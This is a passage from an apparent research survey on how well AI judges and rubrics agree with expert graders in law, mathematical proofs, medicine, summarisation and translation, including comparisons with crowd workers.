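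Some of the rubrics were probably too short to separate three competent answers. Seven of the 16 transactional rubrics have six or fewer criteria, whereas every litigation rubric has at least eight. The attorneys' rubric scores correlated with the intended order at −0.09 on transactional tasks and 0.43 on litigation tasks. For preferences, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.86 and 0.96.

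The attorneys may also have recognised a style. A model told to be excellent may write more assuredly, and a reader comparing two answers side by side can notice this without checking the law. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and add that all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise. They thought a rubric might do better at weighing such mixed cases.

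The attorneys' results, split by years of practice, give another reason not to treat the intended order as the true one. Preferences had a correlation of 0.55 with that order among attorneys with 12 to 15 years of practice, but only 0.22 among those with 20 years or more, although the two groups completed similar numbers of tasks. The most experienced lawyers may have valued something else in the answers.

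The levels were also close together. In the researchers' check, GPT-5.4 preferred an "excellent" answer to a "good" one in 69 of 100 pairs, and a "good" one to an "intermediate" one in 67. The correlation of 0.908 describes the combined preferences of about 17 attorneys per task, which may explain why it is so high for such similar answers. If each attorney independently chose the better answer 69% of the time, the majority of 17 would be right 95% of the time.

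Combining GPT-5.4's preferences by majority vote helped far less. The combined preferences ranked "excellent" above "good" in only 17 of 30 tasks, while the 69% rate would have given about 28 if the errors were independent. The check used a more detailed prompt, which may account for part of the difference. But GPT-5.4 probably also repeated the same error across different answers to a task, which a majority vote can't correct.

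In *JudgmentBench*, the attorneys who used the rubric judged one answer at a time, while those who gave preferences compared two answers without it. The gap could therefore come from the criteria, the side-by-side comparison or both. To separate the two, researchers could have attorneys score single answers without a rubric, or compare pairs with one. *JudgmentBench* suggests using rubrics to guide comparisons instead of adding up points.

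They recommend preferences as the default for legal benchmarks, with rubrics where developers need to know why one answer is better. They favor preferences partly because they were faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score. That advantage depends on the number of answers. Three answers require three comparisons or three scores, but ten answers require 45 comparisons if experts judge every pair. At these speeds, comparing all the pairs would take 86 minutes and scoring the ten answers would take 47. The two methods take about the same time at six answers, although a developer can save time by comparing only some of the pairs. These figures leave out the time experts spent writing the rubrics.

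### Splitting and rewriting the criteria

Developers who do use a rubric must decide how to present it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways:

- The judge receives the whole rubric in one request.
- A language model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
- The judge marks each item on an existing list in a separate request, and a program adds up the marks.
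- A language model splits a general rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- Software called DSPy searches for a better prompt by testing candidates on practice answers that a language model has written and scored.

The team tested these methods with five models on four sets of expert-scored work: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about specialised biology and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', rescaled so that results on different scales are comparable. The table shows the errors for GPT-4.1. The "separate criteria" column gives results with model-written subcriteria for the essays and harmful requests, and with existing lists for the other two sets.

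| Work graded | Whole rubric | Separate criteria | Rewritten rubric | DSPy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

Giving the judge the whole rubric in one request produced the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and tied for the lowest in one more. Many of the differences are small, but some of the more elaborate methods increased error substantially. On the harmful requests, the rewritten rubric more than quadrupled GPT-4.1's error. Dev and colleagues recommend giving the whole rubric in one request by default.

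Their main statistical claim doesn't directly support that recommendation. They report that the single request reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this is relative to weaker judges that also received the whole rubric in one request, so the reduction shows the benefit of a better model. Comparing the methods requires results from the same model, as in the table.

A low error is also weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem. With the DSPy prompt, four different models had the same error on the DNA orders, 0.188, and the same average difference from the baseline judge, most likely because all four gave every record the same score. If so, a judge whose scores don't depend on the work at all can come within 0.19 of the experts on average, and an error of 0.10 or 0.13 is only a modest improvement.

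The results also don't show that experts should avoid writing separate criteria, because a language model produced the subcriteria for the essays and the harmful requests, and an algorithm set their weights using artificial answers. On the biology answers, where doctoral-level biologists wrote the list, separate requests helped the three smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while the errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rose slightly. A small model may lose track of a list with up to 22 items, so the team suggests separate requests as an option for such models.

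### Adding examples and experts' instructions

Examples of scored work can show a judge what a rubric's wording doesn't specify. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this on school essays that trained people had already scored using the original rubrics. Only the AI judges received edited rubrics, which added context and three sample essays with high, medium and low scores. The judges also scored each quality in a separate request.

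On one essay topic, GPT-4o's agreement with the people rose on all five qualities, which included ideas, organisation and word choice. Kendall's tau was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than with separate requests that lacked the examples and context. The same additions didn't help Llama 3.1 70B, whose agreement fell significantly on three of the five qualities. Llama had agreed with people better than GPT-4o at the start, so the examples may have given GPT-4o information that Llama didn't need. When GPT-4o gave a single overall score, cutting the examples from 10–18 to three lowered its agreement from 0.44 to 0.39.

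In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues found that experts' instructions had a larger effect on larger models. They tested judges on short oil and gas drilling reports that a model had written from sensor data. Each judge compared a generated sentence with a correct reference sentence. In one pair, the reference describes running equipment into the well from 6,213 to 6,401 feet and washing down the last section, but the generated sentence describes drilling from 6,250 to 6,350 feet.

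The researchers compared judges that were asked only for a score with judges that also received eight weighted criteria distilled from expert annotators. Matching the main operation counted for half of the score, and minor details counted for about 6%. The criteria substantially improved agreement with the experts, and the improvement grew with model size. Only models with at least 70 billion parameters could apply the criteria well. Smaller models misjudged numbers and technical terms even when given the criteria and the reference sentence.

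In the medical studies, small models marked criteria as well as large ones, but they mostly had to decide whether an answer met a single criterion. The drilling judges had to apply eight together, some of them about exact figures. Benzine and colleagues therefore recommend that the judge score each criterion and a program combine the results. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* reports that the choice of prompt and the method of combining scores greatly changed reliability, even for larger judges.

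### Clarifying criteria without asking the experts

Instructions and examples from people take time to collect, so developers may hope to improve a rubric using only the AI judges. If several judges disagree about a clause, its wording is probably unclear, and a language model could rewrite it. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges and 129,770 requests. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, but recorded the plan in their own files rather than an external registry.

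Claude Opus 5.5 first split each rubric into clauses. The five judges applied the clauses to a small set of items, and the model rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most. The researchers gave it the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. As a control, they had it edit the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, in the same way, because almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement.

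On a set of news summaries that three experts had scored, the targeted edits raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646, while random edits left it at 0.572. The judges' agreement with the experts didn't rise. Kendall's tau between the judges' average score and the experts' changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

The interval is consistent with a small change, but a large improvement is unlikely. The upper limit of 0.021 is well below the 0.05 to 0.11 that GPT-4o gained on the essays when given examples and context, though the tasks were different.

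In two other datasets, HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, the edits had no clear effect on how often the judges agreed with each other or with people. HealthBench was a weak test because the edited clauses applied to only 15% of the items. In all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after the targeted edits than after the random ones. None of these differences was statistically clear, but they give no sign that resolving disagreements among judges makes them agree more with experts.

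This probably happened because the rewriting model had no information about which reading the experts intended. In the fever example, judges might disagree about whether "go to the surgery when it opens" means seeing a doctor today. A model could settle this by rewriting the criterion to accept any advice to see a doctor within 24 hours. All five judges would then give the same mark, even if the paediatrician meant that the baby must be seen before midnight.

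Some confusing criteria can be fixed without an expert. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user follow-up questions. In a check before the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed because it consisted of such questions, but then marked the criterion as met. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' nut question has a similar problem. In their system "yes" normally means that the answer passes, but "yes, a recipe contains nuts" means that it fails. Such criteria can be reworded so that "yes" always means a pass, without changing what the expert wanted.

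Asking the judge to explain its mark first doesn't reliably improve its agreement with experts. With HealthBench's official instructions, which ask for an explanation before the mark, the panel's macro-F1 against physicians was 0.619, compared with 0.681 for a version that asked only for the mark. The instructions also differed in other ways, and Han and Kim hadn't planned this comparison, so the explanation may not have caused the difference.

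The changes that brought judges closer to people mostly added something that a person knew, such as which detail in a conversation mattered, what a high-scoring essay looks like or how much weight an error deserves. The exception was the maths questions, where GPT-4 could supply the missing solution itself. Rewriting clauses without adding such human knowledge made the judges more consistent with one another but not with the experts. Disagreements between judges can still show where an expert's time would be most useful. Han and Kim suggest using these disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels to decide what each clause should mean. Their procedure selected only 23 clauses across the three datasets.

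## What happens when the items are hard

On hard items, agreement depends largely on how much of the answer the rubric includes. The judge can check a response against a criterion that states what a correct answer contains. But if the criterion requires only that "the reasoning is correct", the judge has to solve the problem itself, and it may fail on the items where an expert's knowledge matters most.

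An item can also be hard because the criterion is too vague to settle a borderline case or because the experts disagree with one another. Using a stronger judge helps only when the item was hard because the first judge lacked knowledge.

Most studies of hard items test the judge's knowledge, usually with mathematics, where experts seldom dispute whether a proof is right. Human graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of proofs written by language models, marked their verdicts as uncertain for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

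### One proof under two criteria

Suppose the task is to prove that $p^2 - 1$ is divisible by 24 for every prime number $p$ greater than 3. Here is an invented answer. The expression equals $(p-1)(p+1)$. Both factors are even, so their product is divisible by 8. One of the three consecutive numbers $p-1$, $p$ and $p+1$ is divisible by 3, and it can't be $p$, so the product is also divisible by 3 and therefore by 24.

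Every statement about $p$ in the answer is true, but one step doesn't follow. The product of two even numbers is only guaranteed to be a multiple of 4, as $2 \times 6 = 12$ shows. The answer leaves out the fact that $p-1$ and $p+1$ are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4.

A marking scheme might give three points if the answer "explains that one of the two even factors is a multiple of 4". If the answer omits that explanation, the judge can look for it and find it missing. If the criterion is "the reasoning is correct and complete", the judge has to notice that a true statement lacks a reason, which is much harder.

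The specific criterion can fail too. Another answer might start from the fact that every prime above 3 has the form $6k \pm 1$, so that $p^2 - 1 = 12k(3k \pm 1)$. Either $k$ or $3k \pm 1$ is even, which completes the proof without mentioning a multiple of 4. A judge that only matches text would give this answer no points for the step. *QEDBENCH* (2026) instructed the experts who graded its university-level proofs to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it differed from the reference solution. A judge can follow that instruction only if it can check an unfamiliar proof.

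### Choosing between a right and a wrong answer

*JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether AI judges can tell right answers from wrong ones on difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each item is a pair of answers, labelled by objective correctness rather than anyone's opinion. Guessing would pick the right answer half the time, and many strong models of 2024, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better.

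Current judges do much better, though their scores vary. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two scores for each judge, probably from before and after the researchers tried to steer its behaviour. Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% and 80.5%, Qwen 3.6-27B 90.9% and 87.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 71.4% and 66.9%. If a judge guesses whenever it can't tell, a score of 93.5% means it could tell in 87% of the pairs, and 71.4% means it could tell in only 43%.

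These scores are all consistent with a test of 154 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about four points around 93.5%. *JudgeProfile* may have used only some of the original pairs, and newer models may have seen the questions in training, so the size of the improvement since 2024 is uncertain. Choosing between two answers is also easier than grading one alone, because the judge can use the differences between them to see where to look.

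### Proofs with and without a marking scheme

Proof grading tests rubrics more closely. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Five experts with experience in national olympiads or at a similar level graded the proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the same proofs with no help, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, or with both. The table gives the average distance from the experts' grades, in points.

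| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose error hardly changed with the reference solution but more than halved with the scheme. A reference solution shows one correct method, but the judge still has to work out which steps matter and how many points to deduct for a gap.

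The scheme also brought the models' errors closer together. DeepSeek-R1's error was 1.16 points larger than o3's without help, but the difference fell to 0.23 points with the scheme. This is consistent with the scheme supplying much of the mathematics that the weaker judges lack, although GPT-4o remained well behind.

Without help, all six models scored proofs too high, by an average of 0.9 points for o3 to 2.6 for GPT-4o. The excess was concentrated in bad proofs. On those that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 gave 1.7 too many, presumably because a judge that can't find the error gives credit for a plausible-sounding argument.

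Even with help, the judges agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. With both documents, o3 came within one point of the experts' grade on 76.5% of the proofs, compared with 49.5% without help. Two experts grading the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. o3 was compared with final grades that the experts settled by discussion, so the real gap may be larger.

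The gain from the scheme may not carry over fully to expert-written rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. The experts also graded with the same schemes as the judges. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problem, its grades moved further from the experts'. Part of the gain therefore came from using the same division of points as these particular experts.

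How strictly a judge should apply the scheme depended on its ability. o3 was more accurate when allowed to credit other valid approaches (an error of 0.96, against 1.10 under strict instructions). Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when required to follow the scheme literally. Strict matching will miss some good proofs, but weaker judges apparently credit too many bad ones when given more freedom.

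### When a wrong proof resembles the right one

Matching a proof to the marking scheme can also mislead a judge. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs for which the scores from repeated o3 runs differed from the experts' scores by at least two points. In some, o3 had rewarded an argument for following the marking scheme's structure, even though the argument's central claim was false.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built a test in which this risk is high. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should cost a chosen number of points. This produced 48 proofs, many of them nearly identical to a correct solution. Two experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7, and the team measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

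$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of proofs that receive grade $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Because the formula squares the difference, a three-point error counts nine times as much as a one-point error.

The experts' agreement was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them. For comparison, Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement between human graders who only have to mark a competition proof correct or incorrect.

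The marking scheme did not help every judge. In single runs, 4 of the 14 models that the team tested with and without the reference solution and scheme agreed with the experts more closely without them. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, averaged 0.45 without them and 0.29 with them. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up. Judges may also have been misled by how closely the altered proofs resembled the reference solution. With the scheme, Qwen3.5-27B gave 1.9 points too many on average, as one would expect if it recognised most of the reference solution and overlooked the altered line. The scheme helped all six judges in the study by Ma and colleagues, where the proofs contained the models' own mistakes.

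Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of the shortfall. Ospanov and colleagues also had a model argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate those arguments. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement was 0.63, compared with 0.45 for a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts. The model must have been able to recognise some errors it missed or underrated when grading directly.

The difference between 0.76 and the best judges' scores is only a rough estimate, because the 48 proofs come from just six problems and the research team did the expert grading itself. The newest judges in the study date from spring 2026, so later models may do better.

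### Hard because the criterion is vague

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared the grades that graduate teaching assistants, undergraduate teaching assistants and a language model gave to students' proofs. Many of the disagreements would have remained even with better mathematics. On the quality of the solutions, the two groups of assistants gave the same grade 86.7% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time. On one part of a problem that built on earlier parts, the assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, but the model agreed with them only 33.3% of the time.

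When two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with the assistants, it had often found a real error but treated it as major when they considered it minor. It also took points off students for skipping steps that the assistants knew the course allowed them to skip. Listing those steps in the rubric would probably have helped more than using a stronger model.

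General grading scales also leave room for disagreement. The 0–7 scale in *RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, gives 4 points for "substantial progress", 5 for "one small flaw" and 6 for "negligible issues". Even when an expert and an AI judge find the same missing step, they can easily choose different grades.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026), a French medical study, had AI judges apply a single broad criterion, whether an answer was equivalent in medical meaning to a reference answer. Five language models each answered 100 open-ended questions, and a physician specialising in neurovascular medicine assessed all 500 answers against that criterion. The AI judges made the same decision after receiving the question, the reference and the answer.

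The published precision and recall imply the counts in the table. The last column is calculated from them.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Of these, accepted by the physician | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63 | 48 | 76.6% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 101 | 66 | 76.2% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 130 | 84 | 77.6% | 0.45 |
| MedGemma-27B | 207 | 108 | 71.8% | 0.39 |
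| Phi-3.5-mini | 409 | 147 | 47.0% | 0.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, after training | 183 | 95 | 71.4% | 0.36 |

The physician accepted 150 of the 500 answers, so a judge that rejected every answer would have had 70% raw agreement. Most of the judges did only slightly better. Belmadani and colleagues trained the small Phi model on 184 examples, most of them labelled by a clinician, which raised its raw agreement from 47.0% to 71.4%. Its kappa also improved, but less dramatically than its raw agreement.

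GPT-5.1 accepted 13% of the answers and the untrained Phi model accepted 82%, though both had the same instructions. Some of this gap is a difference in ability, but "equivalent" in the instructions could also be read differently, for example when an answer names the right drug without the dose or gives the right diagnosis with an unnecessary detail. MedGemma's medical training didn't give it a clear advantage, since it agreed with the physician slightly less than the general-purpose Qwen model did after correcting for chance.

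Agreement also depended on which model had written the answer. GPT-5.1 and Gemini rejected physician-approved answers more often when the answers came from a fine-tuned Llama model that wrote briefly. Qwen3-Next-80B agreed with the physician most closely on answers from other Qwen models.

Another clinician labelled only ten of the answers and agreed with the physician on nine. Ten answers are too few to show how closely a second physician would have matched the first, so the study can't show whether a disagreement came from a vague criterion or from one physician's personal standard.

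### Ten physicians and nine judges

MedQADE, a German medical benchmark, involved enough physicians to measure how much they disagree with one another. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, built it from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each card is a sentence with one missing term, such as the name of the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Five language models filled in the gaps, and the team selected 3,800 cards with five answers each. For 80% of these cards, none of the five models reproduced the reference answer word for word, which made the set harder than the original collection.

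Ten physicians marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. All ten marked the same 200 core questions. Two physicians marked each of the other 3,600 questions, and the tenth physician was available to break ties. Nine language models then judged all 19,000 answers. The physicians and the models all had the reference answer, but the instructions described it as a guide, not the basis for marking. A correct synonym was supposed to count as correct, so judging still required some medical knowledge.

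On the core questions, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority at a kappa of 0.694 (87.8% raw agreement). A single physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at a kappa of 0.709 (88.3% raw agreement). The next best judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, had a kappa of 0.616, and the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, had 0.327.

Pairs of physicians agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.612, but this would have been too low a benchmark for a judge compared with a majority. The interval around Gemini 3 Flash's kappa runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so its agreement with the majority could be noticeably worse than a physician's or slightly better.

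In this benchmark, the models that filled the gaps had to answer with a single word or a short term, which is easy for a judge to compare with a reference. That may be one reason agreement was so much higher than in the French study.

The physicians may also have been a weaker standard of comparison than their number suggests, because eight of the ten work in neurology departments and the flashcards cover medicine generally. Cardiologists might agree with each other about a heart question more often than neurologists do, and a judge would then have to meet a higher standard.

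Combining judges brought almost no improvement. The best combination of five models had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though Philipp and colleagues chose the combination using the same questions they tested it on.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Five of the nine judges had also written the answers. Philipp and colleagues found that four of the five accepted their own answers more often than judges from other model families accepted those same answers, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own 4 points less often. Judges were also more generous to another model from their own family in five of six comparisons.

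This method can't fully separate favouritism from general leniency, because a judge that accepts 10 points more of everyone's answers would show the same 10-point difference on its own answers. Comparing the judge's leniency on its own answers with its leniency on other models' answers would remove this problem.

Ma and colleagues' results allow that comparison for proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own proofs 1.42 points higher than the experts did, DeepSeek-R1's 0.45 points higher, and o3's almost the same. DeepSeek-R1 graded its own proofs 0.99 points higher than the experts did and Gemini's higher by about as much, while o3 graded its own slightly lower. Favouring one's own answers is common among judges but not universal.

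Hard questions may reduce agreement between AI judges and experts. A model that names the wrong enzyme because it has learned a false fact is likely to accept the same enzyme when it judges the answer. Accepting its own errors can also distort a ranking in which the judge is also a competitor.

### How an average hides the hardest items

The physicians in MedQADE also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. They often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.208), so a high average difficulty rating may mean that a question needs rare knowledge or that it fell outside most of the raters' specialties. The models still did worse on questions with higher average ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered 75.9% of the easiest group correctly and 47.3% of the hardest.

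Philipp and colleagues report the judges' agreement for the 200 core questions as a whole, not by difficulty. This matters because only 160 of the 3,800 questions, or 4.2%, were in the hardest group. Suppose a judge agrees with the physicians on 89% of the other answers but on only 60% of the hardest. If the core has the same mix of questions, its overall agreement is

$$0.958 \times 0.89 + 0.042 \times 0.60 \approx 0.878$$

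That is exactly Gemini 3 Flash's 87.8%. There is no evidence that it did this badly on hard questions, but the published average can't rule it out. A judge that tossed a coin on the hardest group would score less than half a point lower overall.

The same problem affects rankings of AI models on mathematical proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader and human experts scored 840 proofs by 14 models. The grader's average grades for the models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Each model contributed 60 proofs, so many of the errors on individual proofs could cancel out. The researchers still recommend that people check the grades of individual proofs.

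An expert who is unsure can abstain, so the developer knows which answers need a second opinion. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers in the easiest group of MedQADE questions and 13.7% in the hardest, where some physicians abstained on more than 40%. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained.

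The two smallest judges abstained more often, on 4.2% and 6.4% of the answers, but their abstentions did not increase with difficulty. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest. Only GPT-5 Nano's rate rose with difficulty, from 0.08% to 1.38%, or 11 of the 800 answers in the hardest group.

When a physician abstained, Philipp and colleagues left that mark out of the agreement figures, so the 0.709 covers only the answers that each physician felt able to judge. Gemini 3 Flash was scored on the rest too, which makes its 0.694 a little more impressive as a measure of accuracy. But a judge that always gives a verdict doesn't show a developer which doubtful cases to send to a doctor. Philipp and colleagues add that more abstentions by the judge would help only if they fell on the answers it gets wrong, which their study didn't test.

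To find out how well a judge agrees with experts on hard items, a developer has to deliberately collect enough of them. A random set of 200 MedQADE questions contains about eight from the hardest group, with about 42 answers in total. If the judge agreed with the physicians on 60% of those answers, the margin of error would be at least 15 percentage points.

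## Crowd workers and trained specialists judging text and translation

Before language models could grade text, researchers who couldn't afford experts often hired crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Like an AI judge, a crowd worker applies written instructions in place of the expert. Several studies had crowd workers and specialists judge the same kinds of text, which gives some idea of how much of a specialist's judgment an untrained reader can pick up from written instructions. The crowd workers usually judged very differently from the specialists, but they often had only a few sentences of instructions.

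### Marking errors in translations

The specialists received the most detailed instructions in these studies. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark errors in news translations from WMT 2020, an annual competition for translation systems. The translators marked ten sets of English-to-German translations, three of them written by people, and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, two of them written by people. Machines produced the rest.

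1. The translator reads the source and the translation side by side, one segment (a sentence or a few) at a time, with the whole document in view.
2. She highlights every error in the segment, up to the five most severe. If the segment is too garbled to separate the errors, she marks all of it as "non-translation".
3. She gives each error a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar, terminology or awkward style.
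4. She gives it a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, a minor one is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning, and a neutral mark records a personal preference.
5. The researchers add up the points: 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation, 25 for a non-translation and 0 for a neutral mark. They then average the totals of three translators, so 0 is a perfect score and 25 the worst.

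If a segment contains a mistranslated word, an awkward phrase and the wrong kind of quotation mark, a translator who considers the mistranslation major gives it 6.1 points, while a colleague who considers it minor gives it 2.1. The guidelines define each severity in one sentence and leave the rest to the translator's judgment. The team kept them short because its translators already had experience assessing translations. Even so, the strictest translator on the Chinese texts gave 1.8 times as many points as the most lenient, although the team had balanced their workloads.

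The team also collected scores on a simpler scale from 0 to 6 from both crowd workers and a separate group of professional translators, so the two groups can be compared on the same scale. The table gives the Spearman correlation, calculated from the published ranks, between each ranking of the ten sets and the ranking from the error scheme. The original competition scored only nine of the ten Chinese-to-English sets.

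| Raters and scale | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original competition, 0 to 100 | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Professional translators, 0 to 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The professionals ranked the systems almost identically with either method, so the choice of raters affected the ranking more than the level of detail in the instructions. On single segments the two methods agreed much less, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.5. The crowd did well on German but poorly on Chinese, where the machine systems were closer together in quality. The crowd's averages were also noisier because it gave each segment only one score, while the professionals gave three.

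Crowd workers were more generous too. They gave the weakest German system an average of 4.85 out of 6, and the professionals gave it 3.32. The crowd's averages for the ten German sets were all within half a point of each other, while the professionals' were spread over 1.8 points.

The two groups' ratings supported different conclusions about whether machines had caught up with human translators. Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, in both languages and with both methods. With the error scheme, where lower is better, the human translations into German scored 0.75 to 1.41 points, and the best machine scored 2.02. The crowd ranked a machine first for Chinese to English and put one of the two human translations seventh. In the original competition, the only human translation from Chinese that received a score came last.

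One set of German translations suggests why. Linguists had reworded existing translations as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. The professionals ranked these paraphrases third, behind only the other two human sets, while the crowd ranked them fifth. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. But the raters in the original competition, who for German were researchers and translators, ranked the paraphrases last, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

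No crowd workers used the error scheme, so the study can't show whether the scheme would have helped them recognise errors they would otherwise have missed, or whether they would have used it to mark different errors from the specialists.

### Crowd and expert ratings of summaries

For *SummEval* (2020), crowd workers and experts scored machine-written news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49) than the experts did in their first round (0.41), but the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. Han and Kim later tested their rubric edits on the *SummEval* collection.

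Random mistakes can't easily explain this result. If the two groups were judging the same quality with this much noise, their averages should have correlated at about $\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.41} \approx 0.45$ or higher. The crowd workers apparently shared an understanding of the task that differed from the experts'. In one case they classified fluency errors as factual errors, and in another they gave average scores to a summary that the experts had given top marks.

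The experts then scored the summaries in a second round, which can raise agreement almost automatically. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three experienced raters discussed every summary on which their scores differed by two points or more until the difference was at most one. Agreement after discussion doesn't show how closely the raters would have agreed on their own.

*Rating Roulette* (2025), a later analysis of the SummEval ratings, gives the results by criterion. The experts' alpha was 0.80 on consistency, 0.59 on fluency and 0.40 on relevance. The crowd workers' alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four criteria. Agreement between the crowd workers and the experts was at most 0.25.

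Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, imitated a research conference's expert evaluation of summarisation systems, using non-expert judges recruited on Mechanical Turk. These judges did not reproduce the experts' ranking of the systems.

The largest gap in accuracy comes from a test with known answers. For *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) needed people to check long summaries against their sources. They screened candidates by asking whether a science-fiction story supported a highlighted clause of its summary. They had altered half of the clauses by negating them or swapping a name. In an example from their guidelines, the summary says Lemuel knocks down Retief, but in the story Retief knocks down Lemuel.

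Crowd workers were right 62% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. After a correction for lucky guesses, the crowd workers knew the answer for about 24% of the clauses and the freelancers for 80%.

The freelancers weren't experts in the sense that a paediatrician is, since anyone who reads the story carefully can find out who knocked down whom. But the stories run to about 5,000 words. The freelancers earned an hourly rate, so they had no reason to hurry. The crowd workers had passed the platform's quality filters, which evidently didn't select people who could do this task.

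### Coherence in emails and online posts

Lai and Tetreault (2018), in *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, compared how experienced annotators and crowd workers judged coherence, which raters can't check against a source. They collected 1,200 texts of each of four kinds. Three experienced annotators from a pool of 13 and five crowd workers from a pool of 62 rated each text's coherence as low, medium or high. The instructions defined a coherent text as easy to understand, well organised and free of details that don't support its main point. The table shows how closely the raters in each group agreed with one another, measured by the intraclass correlation.

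| Texts | Crowd workers | Experienced annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers posts | 0.113 | 0.557 |
| Emails from Hillary Clinton's office | 0.270 | 0.398 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.141 | 0.428 |
| Yelp business reviews | 0.120 | 0.304 |

The table doesn't show how closely the crowd workers agree with the experienced annotators, but workers who hardly agree with each other can't all agree closely with the experienced annotators. Averaging the workers' ratings would help if their errors were independent. If these figures describe single raters, matching the reliability of one experienced annotator would take about ten crowd workers on the Yahoo posts but only two on the Clinton emails.

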